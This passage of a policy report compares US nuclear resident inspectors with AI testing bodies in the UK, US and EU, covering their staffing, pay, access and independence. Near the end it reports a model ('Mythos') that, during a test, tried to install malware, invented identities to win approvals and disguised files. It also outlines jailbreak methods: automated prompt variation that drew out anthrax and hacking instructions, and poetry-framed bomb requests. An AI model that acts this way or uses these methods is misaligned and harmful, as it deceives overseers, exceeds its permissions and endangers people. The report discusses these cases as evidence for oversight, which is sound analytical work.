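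The commissioners approved the scheme in June 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports that the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the expansion, and that every operating site had residents by 1981. In an early account, the NRC reported that it already relied less on reading records because residents could watch the work.

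### What residents do, and who helps them

Resident inspectors read the control-room log, watch operators at work, walk round the plant, and observe tests and repairs of important equipment. They also check that the owner has fixed the faults it has recorded, and they hear safety complaints from employees. The NRC said in December 2022 that each plant had at least two residents and that there were about 150 in all, including some at nuclear fuel factories and construction sites. The public can read their assessments in quarterly reports, according to the NRC web page *Resident Inspector Program*.

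A resident inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to the plant's operators and to her own managers. The agency then decides whether to take enforcement action, up to ordering a shutdown. The resident's advantage is that she can walk around the plant without an escort on any working day, and sometimes at night or at weekends.

Some resident inspectors served in the US Navy's nuclear programme or worked in the nuclear industry, while others come straight from college. Their training is largely an apprenticeship. NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only four courses. An experienced inspector watches the trainee carry out each task and marks it "met standards" or "not ready yet", and a manager checks that the trainee is ready before she takes up a post at a plant. At the end of the training,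 at least three assessors question her about practice cases she has had 30 to 45 days to prepare. Trainees don't need to have run a reactor. A recruit from the Navy may bring contributory expertise, but a graduate has to acquire interactional expertise by working alongside inspectors and plant staff.

Congress worried early on that one person could not know everything about a power plant. The NRC replied in 1980 that resident inspectors were generalists and that specialists from the regional offices would support them. This support has been patchy. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that only 52% of residents surveyed by the NRC's inspector general in 2014 felt they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions. In the same survey, 19% thought the agency did not properly consider people's backgrounds when it assigned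 them to sites.

Lochbaum had seen this himself as an instructor at the NRC's training centre, where he taught the course on boiling-water reactors. These boil water in the reactor, while the other main type in the United States, the pressurised-water reactor, keeps it under pressure. One of his students had spent 30 years in industry working only on pressurised-water reactors. Another, straight out of college, did well on the course, and the NRC promptly posted him to a pressurised-water plant.

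The NRC also limits residents' social lives. Conduct rules that GAO reprinted in 1983 forbade inspectors to eat out with a plant's staff, even if they paid their own way, though they could accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. The NRC told Congress, when asking for help with residents' moving and commuting costs, that residents could not share cars with plant employees. More recent guidance discourages residents from joining social activities that include plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any existing relationships. These limits are hard on residents, who often live in small communities near remote plants. Residents may also learn less as a result, since Collins picked up his physics partly from informal talk.

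### Three years, five years, no limit, five, seven

Rules on socializing do little about the familiarity that builds up at work, so the NRC also limits how long an inspector can be assigned to one site. It raised the limit from three years to five in 1981 because inflation and high mortgage rates had made moving expensive, and many of the first resident inspectors had left. The agency also judged that objectivity had not yet been a problem, and expected that placing two or more resident inspectors at many sites would reduce the risk of inspectors losing it.

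Even the five-year limit was slow to take effect. By 1983 the NRC had not forced any resident to move, because it feared that many would resign. It estimated that a resident would lose about $7,700 on each move. In about a year around 1980, it had already lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move to a plant or expected to be.

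In *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, GAO argued against compulsory moves. Residents generally told its auditors that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant, because plants and their operating procedures were not standardized. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. The estimate comes from interviews with 21 residents, who were not chosen at random and had an interest in not having to move. Other estimates of the time needed were as low as six months.

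GAO preferred other safeguards, such as changing a resident's supervisor every three years and sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time. One resident said he had to judge whether his plant was clean, which was hard to do without seeing other plants. GAO also noted that Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory moves, and that its regulator had not identified any loss of objectivity.

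The NRC agreed, and in January 1984 it stopped fixing the length of a tour. Four years later it went back to a five-year maximum to protect objectivity, get a fresh look at each plant, and build a pool of experienced inspectors who could later work in its offices. It later proposed suspending the five-year rule for two years from fiscal 1999 to save $1.75 million, and noted that the suspension could also serve as a pilot for a longer limit. By 2005 the standard maximum was seven years, according to NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005). NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) gives the same maximum and also refers to a four-year minimum. The agency tracks exceptions to both.

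The table subtracts the one to two years of learning from each limit.

| Maximum tour | When the limit was in force | Fully proficient years in a completed tour | Share of the tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Until 1981 | 1 to 2 | 33% to 67% |
| 5 years | 1981 to 1984, and again from 1988 | 3 to 4 | 60% to 80% |
| No fixed limit | 1984 to 1988 | No set maximum | No set maximum |
| 7 years | Phased in from fiscal 1998, and the current limit | 5 to 6 | 71% to 86% |

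If a resident inspector takes a year or two to become proficient at a plant, lengthening her assignment from three years to five at least doubles her proficient time there, and lengthening it from five to seven increases that time by half or slightly more. This calculation oversimplifies learning, since a newcomer is useful well before she is proficient. A resident who moves to another plant also keeps her general knowledge of reactors and inspection. If a plant's two residents arrive at different times, one can teach the other.

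Neither the table nor the NRC's history shows how much objectivity is lost when inspectors serve longer tours. Callan's paper says that past experience indicated that the five-year policy had contributed to objectivity, but gives no measurement. The agency had no obvious way to measure it. Its supervisors judged objectivity from patterns in an inspector's conduct, such as whether she checked what the plant told her. The criteria that GAO reprinted also included supporting management's final decisions and broadly agreeing with regional managers about how serious an event was. An inspector who had become too lenient with a plant would do well on both of these criteria if her managers also trusted the plant.

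The NRC could learn more by studying what happens when one resident inspector replaces another. If the new inspector soon reports old faults that her predecessor had not reported, the predecessor may have stayed too long. A new inspector might also miss faults for lack of experience, so the study would have to check how long each fault had existed as well as count the findings.

### Who was leaving in 1997

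A tour limit affects only residents who would otherwise stay longer, and by 1997 many were leaving before they reached it. Callan reports the following losses from a programme of about 170 to 175 people.

| Fiscal year | Left the NRC | Moved to other NRC jobs | Total | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 11.0% |
| 1995 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 13.5% |
| 1996 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 15.5% |
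| 1997 | 17 | 22 | 39 | 22.3% |

In fiscal 1997, more than a fifth of resident inspectors left the programme, not counting those who moved from one plant to another. If every resident served exactly five years, only a fifth of the posts would fall vacant each year. Of the 17 people who left the agency, only one was retiring and ten were senior residents. Seven senior residents had left the agency in the previous three years combined.

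Plants may therefore have lost more knowledge through attrition than through rotation. The figures are inconclusive because they do not separate people who had reached the five-year limit from those who left for a better job, and some may have left early to avoid a forced move. The agency kept some of what the 22 internal movers knew, since one purpose of the limit was to bring residents' experience into its offices.

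Residents' average time at their current site also fell between April 1994 and November 1997, from 1.79 to 1.36 years for ordinary residents and from 2.33 to 2.13 years for senior ones. These averages count only time served so far, so they are shorter than the tours people eventually complete. If everyone stayed five years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average on any day would be 2.5 years. The senior residents' average was not far below that, but the ordinary residents' was well below it, which suggests that many of them moved on long before five years, though a recent wave of new arrivals would also lower the average. Some of the moves were promotions to senior posts.

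By GAO's estimate of how long it takes to learn a plant, the average ordinary resident in late 1997 was still learning or had only just finished. Raising the maximum stay to seven years could not help where residents left after two. Many residents were also still learning to inspect. Almost no one inside the NRC had applied for the vacancies, and the agency often filled them with people who had never worked for it, though many had some experience of nuclear plants. Trainees often went to a site within six months of joining and completed their qualification there. The NRC also cut the staff positions in its training programme for residents from ten to five during this period.

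### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid ate a hole in its reactor's lid. A cracked tube through the lid had leaked cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. In March 2002, during repairs, the tube tipped sideways, which should have been impossible because more than six inches of steel surrounded it. Staff investigated and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick had been holding in water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch.

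The lining bulged slightly but held. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. If the lining and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

An NRC task force examined why the agency had missed the damage. It interviewed staff in all four regional offices the NRC had at the time and reviewed the plant's records. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* lets readers consider separately whether the residents could see the problem, whether they understood what they saw, and what they and their managers did about it.

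The resident inspectors were in a position to see many warning signs. For years the reactor had been losing small amounts of water inside the containment building around it. Boric acid settled on the building's air coolers, and staff had to clean them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. It also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, which staff normally changed once a month but at times had to change daily. In 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material that a laboratory identified as iron oxide, which meant that steel was rusting somewhere. The plant had also found boric acid on the reactor's lid during its refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The task force concluded that by the spring of 2000 the residents knew most, if not all, of what they needed.

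However, inspectors stationed at the plant were not always near the damage. The two residents entered the containment building a combined seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns, while residents at another site made 16 entries during one shutdown. Visiting inspectors got closer to the damage. One watched tests on the lid the same week a video recorded heavy deposits there, but he did not remember seeing boric acid.

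The senior resident inspector's lack of knowledge was a more serious problem. He learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not think they were important. He remembered white crystals, while the plant's report described red and brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick and estimated the total at 15 gallons. He was not sure which report he had read.

He had some reason for confidence. The year before, he had inspected the plant's response to boric acid corrosion on a valve and formed a favourable view of its controls. The NRC and the industry also believed that escaping water would flash to steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. Yet tests had shown that boric acid in solution, which might escape from a cracked tube, could corrode steel at about four inches a year, enough to go through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months. Some people at the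 NRC knew of these results, but most did not. The senior resident missed the same risk as the industry he inspected, which can easily happen to an interactional expert.

The senior resident and his managers also failed to follow up. He did not tell his supervisor about the deposits. The supervisor already knew about the leakage, the coolers and the filters, and recorded them in his logbook for about three years. The supervisor said that he usually raised such matters at the regional office's daily meeting, but most senior managers did not remember hearing about them. Inspectors discussed the leak in five consecutive reports in 1999, and noted in the last that the plant would search thoroughly for its source during the 2000 shutdown. The NRC never checked whether the search took place. In 2001, a team reviewing how the plant handled problems chose cases from a list of one-line summaries and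 did not choose the one about boric acid.

The NRC had an optional inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in 2001 for lack of use. NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and focused on other plants. The known leak was also well within the legal limit.

Of these failures, the lack of knowledge probably mattered most, since people rarely investigate something they think is harmless. GAO reached a similar view, finding that inspectors did not fully report the signs because they did not know the signs could indicate a serious problem. NRC officials said that the agency would have acted on a report only if it had considered the signs significant. Better follow-up might still have uncovered the damage by accident, because anyone who insisted on finding the source of the rust would eventually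 have had to look at the lid.

Longer tours might not have helped. With more years at Davis-Besse, a resident would have learned more about that plant, including its staff's explanations for the leak, which were plausible but wrong. The resident lacked knowledge from elsewhere, such as the corrosion tests and the history of similar cracks at other plants, beginning with one in France in 1991. The NRC requires residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. This is useful, but it is a slow way to learn about research, so specialists who know the research have to tell residents which signs to look for.

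It is also hard to say whether the senior resident had lost his objectivity, because an inspector who believes the plant's explanation because she likes the staff behaves much like one who doesn't know enough to question it. The task force found that the NRC had not questioned several of the plant's assumptions enough, but either cause could explain this.

The same report gives a good example of what resident inspectors can do. In December 1998, staff at Davis-Besse found a leaking valve and planned to repair it without removing the insulation. An NRC inspector asked about corrosion underneath. When the staff removed the insulation, they found a second leak, running about three-quarters of the way round a joint. The NRC's inspection report then praised the plant's efforts to minimise the leak, but its summary did not mention that an inspector had prompted the work. Davis-Besse alone is a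 poor guide to how often residents succeed, because successes like this are more easily left out of the record than a hole in a reactor.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC then required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained inspectors about boric acid. GAO thought these changes addressed the problem at Davis-Besse better than they addressed future problems, because the NRC still had no adequate way to detect early signs that safety at a plant was getting worse. The NRC disagreed that it needed more ways to detect them.

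### Pressure for leaner inspections

Two recent measures could change how much inspection work resident inspectors do, though both concern the NRC's oversight as a whole. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to look for ways to make its oversight and inspections more efficient. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed it to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. In August 2025 the NRC still described residents as its "eyes and ears" and offered them special pay and relocation and retention bonuses.

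Reducing the number of compulsory checks might give resident inspectors more time to follow up odd signs such as a rusty filter. But if the agency cut their hours along with the checks, it would lose the part of the job that depends most on being on site. After Davis-Besse, the hours residents have for following up odd signs are probably more useful to track than the number of inspections they complete.

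### Would residents work at research sites?

The NRC posts resident inspectors only to power plants, reactors under construction and certain fuel facilities. It inspects university research reactors periodically, as it does hospitals and companies that use radioactive materials, with the frequency depending on the risk. These sites are generally much smaller than power plants and can do less damage. Still, the NRC has more experience with resident inspectors than any other agency, and it has not chosen to use them at the research sites it regulates.

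There are too many pathogen laboratories for most of them to have a resident inspector. To put one in each registered laboratory, the Select Agent Program would have needed more than four times the inspector posts it had in 2017. The expense might be justified at a few of the largest sites with the highest level of containment. A resident there could watch people's technique on ordinary days and enter the laboratory often enough for staff to get used to the inspector's presence.

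A resident inspector's knowledge would probably go out of date faster at a laboratory than at a nuclear plant. A laboratory may take up a new organism or method during a single tour, so she would have to keep relearning part of the site. She might also find it harder to avoid befriending the people she inspected if she came from the same small scientific field. She would need specialists to call on, as residents at nuclear plants do, and regular time at other laboratories. The Davis-Besse case suggests that her agency should also decide in advance who must act when she reports something odd that breaks no rule.

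AI companies have promised a partly similar arrangement. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. These evaluators would work inside the company they assess, as resident inspectors do, but they would work for an outside body rather than a government regulator, and they would be there because the company had agreed to it.

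The pledges leave the important terms to be worked out between each company and its evaluators. NRC residents can walk around the plant without an escort and talk to its employees. Comparable access for an evaluator would mean seeing models during training, reading the records of tests that went badly, and speaking to engineers without a manager present. A company that can withdraw access whenever it likes also has leverage over the evaluator that no plant owner has over a resident.

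The length of stay also needs a different calculation. If an evaluator took one to two years to learn a company's systems, as resident inspectors do with a plant, the company might replace its leading model more than once before she was fully proficient. A short posting would waste much of her learning, but a long one would raise the worry about objectivity that led the NRC to limit tours. Her employer could borrow the NRC's other precautions, such as regular work at another company and frequent visits from a supervisor.

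Reporting is the hardest part to copy. The inspectors at Davis-Besse worked for a regulator that could shut the plant, yet the warning signs they saw led to no action. An embedded evaluator who noticed something equally odd would need to report it to someone outside the company who had either the legal power or the company's advance agreement to stop work while they investigated.

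## Hiring from frontier AI companies: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, but it cannot compel an AI company to do anything. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI does not approve or ban models. It tests them before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. AISI is therefore good evidence of how a state can acquire AI expertise, but not of how a regulator would use it on a company that refused to cooperate.

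The institute began with a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times, for a May 2026 report, that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). To test these companies' models, the government needed people the companies were also trying to hire.

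### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service normally has to fill its posts through fair and open competition, which makes it harder for officials to give jobs to their friends. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them or if they let someone take part in a government employment scheme.

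AISI approached the Commission in 2024. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives this account of what followed:

1. DSIT made a business case. It argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government did not have the specialised skills.
2. The Commission granted "class approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people within set limits on the type of role and the method of recruitment.
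3. AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI reported regularly on its hiring, and the Commission checked that it was keeping to the conditions.
5. As its confidence grew, the Commission expanded the pilot and let DSIT use more exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

Speed was a large part of the appeal of hiring through exceptions. The Commission says AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, though it does not report how close AISI has come to this. It also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so hiring this way may make some turnover at AISI inevitable.

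Interviews are a reasonable substitute for open competition only if the interviewers can judge the answers. A department with no AI experts would have as much trouble choosing its first ones as the outside markers had in Collins's physics test. Progress reports from the AI Security Institute suggest that it got round this by starting with people who had established reputations and could help to judge later candidates. In its first 11 weeks it recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as well as professors from Cambridge and Oxford. Leaders from OpenAI had joined by October 2023, and leaders from DeepMind and 23 new researchers had joined by February 2024.

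Some of these early recruits joined before AISI took its problem to the Commission, so class approvals helped the institute grow but do not explain how it began. The Commission does not say how many people AISI has hired this way. It publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level in the senior civil service) and above, and most engineers probably rank below that.

### What AISI pays

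AISI pays a base salary plus a technical allowance, outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Its late 2026 advertisement, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, gives the rates below and says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150 to £34,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
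| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460 to £46,460 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835 to £51,835 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525 to £58,525 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 37% and 49% of total pay. The top two levels have the same base salary, so the allowance accounts for the whole difference in pay between them. AISI can therefore pay a machine-learning engineer far more than the base salary without raising it.

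Splitting pay into a base salary and an allowance has some drawbacks for staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement open in August 2026, offers an employer's pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. At the top level that came to about £21,600 a year, or 15% of total pay. Base salaries have since risen by £1,000 to £1,870, but AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount at every level, so total pay has not risen.

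Good figures for AI companies are harder to find. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had walked away from "multimillion-dollar pay packages", but it did not give individual amounts, the share paid in stock, or the number of years each package covered. AISI cannot compete on pay in any case, but the size of the gap depends on these details. A $2 million package would be worth about ten times AISI's top annual rate, which the newspaper converted to $195,000, if it covered one year, and about two and a half times that rate if it covered four.

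AISI instead lets its staff test unreleased models from several companies, which an employee of any one company could rarely do. Staff can also publish, and they get five days a year for learning and funding for conferences, which Select Agent inspectors could rarely attend. Some AISI staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay for a whole career.

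### Who came, and how many have left

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By June 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, although The New York Times had reported roughly 100 employees of all kinds a month earlier. The two counts are slightly inconsistent, but either would mean the institute had grown quickly.

Several of the UK AI Security Institute's leaders came from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

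It is less clear how many of the other staff worked at such companies. AISI says they come from industry, academia and non-profit laboratories but does not give numbers for each. Xander Davies, 25, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, attended Harvard and then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI may therefore be hiring a small group of senior people from the companies and training many others itself. That would make it less dependent on the companies for staff, but fewer of its staff would know how the companies work from the inside.

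Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced AISI's founding director in 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. He was still interim director in mid-2026. Leung had been advising the prime minister alongside her AISI job since August 2025. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement said the prime minister would get a new adviser but did not name a new chief technology officer.

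AISI publishes no figures on staff turnover or on where people go when they leave. Some British officials have moved to AI companies, but these cases do not show how common such moves are. Many people could also have left during the growth from 30 to 100 people, since a team can double in size while losing a quarter of its members each year.

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave with stress, and that a heavy testing schedule and fears about the technology had lowered morale. This account comes from a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which adds that many researchers are resigning but does not distinguish between AISI and the AI companies. If burnout is common, higher pay might not keep staff much longer.

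### What skilled testers found

The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. It refused when they asked directly. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

An inspector with a checklist could have asked the same opening question, seen the refusal, and recorded that the safeguard worked. Showing that it didn't required contributory expertise, because someone had to write the algorithm and know how to vary the prompts. The demonstration is evidence that the safeguard was weak, but it doesn't establish that the weapon would work, because the newspaper did not report whether anyone had checked the recipe.

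The same team took about six hours to get round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking advice. The time is as useful as the result because, although every safeguard may fail eventually, a developer can compare those six hours of expert work with the time needed to break the safeguards on its next version.

Eastern Eye reports that during a test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour and said they had not seen such behaviour before.

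A test that recorded only whether the model completed its task would have missed all of this. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, similarly argues in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will not see a serious mistake it made on the way. AISI's researchers had to follow what the model was doing as it worked, and they could call the behaviour new only because they had tested many earlier models. Eastern Eye's account is second-hand, however, and omits the instructions the model received, which could affect how surprising its behaviour was.

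In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is strong evidence that its staff can break safeguards. There is less public evidence about whether the companies then repaired them well, because AISI shares much of its work only with those companies and certain government agencies.

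### Staff, money, computers and access

Besides skilled staff, AISI has £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and access to models before their release. Even if it paid 100 technical staff at the top rate, their salaries and pension contributions would come to about £17 million, a quarter of the annual budget. The rest can pay for other staff, computing and grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

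Some tests need these resources more than others. Academics in Italy got a model to provide bomb-related instructions by putting their requests into poetry, which takes few resources to try on any public chatbot. AISI has also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. To run that test, somebody has to build the network and pay for long runs of the model.

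Access matters most for testing a model before the public can use it. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September it could not get access to the later Mythos 5.1, although it presumably still had much the same staff, budget and computers.

The effects of skilled staff and of access to models are hard to separate because skilled staff may help AISI get access. Davies says that companies strengthen their systems by working with his team, which gives them a reason to keep sending models. A team that only handled paperwork would offer them much less. But this makes AISI depend on staying useful to the companies it tests, and a regulator sometimes has to act against companies' wishes.

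AISI has less access to AI companies than it would like. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build their top models, while AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold the details of training. Staff who used to work at these companies can fill some of the gap from memory, at least until the companies change their methods.

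Doing research gives AISI's staff knowledge that they could not get from companies' reports. In *Reflections on AISI*, a senior scientist who came from DeepMind recalls that he expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice. He describes AISI's later work on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. No developer was using such measures when the work began, so a body that waited to inspect deployed ones would at first have had nothing to study. AISI's researchers had to build simulated defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind.

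### Shares and former employers

People who leave an AI company may still own part of it, and this could influence how they judge its models or those of its rivals. The best-known case at AISI is its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

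DSIT (2024) publishes the interests of its board members and of people whom ministers appoint directly, including Hogarth, the chair, so the public can check quite a lot about him. He remained a partner in an investment firm and agreed on measures with the department's most senior official to manage possible conflicts.

The published registers do not cover the staff who run the tests. The Civil Service Code sets general standards for their behaviour, but AISI has not published a rule on whether recruits must sell shares in a former employer or may test its models. AISI may well have such rules internally, but without seeing them, an outsider cannot tell whether the person who judged a model safe would profit from its success.

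A rule on shares would be fairly easy to write, but it would have to cover rivals too, since a researcher with shares in one company could gain from a harsh finding about another. Keeping people away from their former employer's models would be more of a loss to the institute. Someone who helped to train OpenAI's models is likely to know where to look for their weaknesses, and with so few leading companies, a ban would keep that person off a large part of the institute's work. AISI could publish whatever rule it uses without naming staff.

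### The American centre

The United States set out to build something similar. Its AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him among the members of the institute's first leadership team. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

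The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to be the industry's main government contact for testing, establish voluntary agreements and help develop voluntary standards. Like AISI, it cannot make a company hand over a model.

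CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. That would pay about 50 people at AISI's top rate, with nothing left for computers or other expenses. NIST describes its teams as small and hires only US citizens. AISI invites people of any nationality to apply, but warns that some roles may not be open to all of them. Being able to hire foreign nationals is useful for an institute in a country without a major AI developer of its own.

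The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he was out within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* gives a milder account, saying Burns was still going through the paperwork when the department picked somebody else.

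If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same work that qualified him for it. It would be reasonable to have some concern about a recent employee of a company that the centre tests. An agency can deal with that by making him sell any shares and leaving decisions about Anthropic to a colleague. Dismissing him removed the conflict of interest, but the centre also lost his expertise, and other researchers may have concluded that a former employer could count against them whatever they did.

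His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent leader, and NIST's director was doing both jobs. The Associated Press also reported that other people had left and that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which led members of Congress to ask why.

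Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. GAO's definition of independence would not settle this disagreement, because it does not cover separation from politicians.

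AISI is close to political power as well. It advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office as a reason to apply, and for a year its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. But these links are public, and AISI still publishes a good deal of its research, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if its findings change to suit the government, and a much better one than they would have with a centre that reports informally and publishes nothing.

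### The EU AI Office

The European Union instead gave an agency legal powers first and then looked for enough people to use them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

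The office can now demand information, order a company to correct a fault, and impose fines. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that companies would also have to give the office access to their models where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fines for breaches other than prohibited practices can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

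Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units that will do most of the enforcement had 71 people between them in August 2026. Those 71 include lawyers and administrators, so the office probably has far fewer people than AISI who can build and run a difficult test. It also has a panel of 60 independent experts, who can advise it but are not on its staff.

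The European Commission hopes to add about 40 people in 2027 if the budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the new staff will be technical. The technology specialists would develop and run tests of models and join lawyers in investigating possible breaches of the Act. AISI's testers don't carry out such investigations because they have no law to enforce.

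The Commission offers less attractive terms than AISI. New staff get a one-year contract, which can be extended to a total of six years. If it takes one to two years to get to know an AI company, as it does a nuclear plant, a specialist's first contract could end just as she became fully useful. The six-year cap would also push experienced people out of these contracts, and some would probably look for work at the companies they had supervised.

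The 2026 call doesn't list salaries. Earlier advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, compared with roughly $87,000 to $195,000 at AISI. EU staff pay very little tax, which narrows the gap, but an experienced engineer would still usually earn more in London, and much more at an AI company.

Hiring is also slower and more restricted. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test as well as an interview. Applications closed in September 2026 for posts that will become available during 2027, by which time many candidates will have taken other jobs. The Commission might be cautious about foreigners because of what happened in 2023, when it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, and she withdrew after critics, including the French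 president, objected to her nationality (Euronews, 2025).

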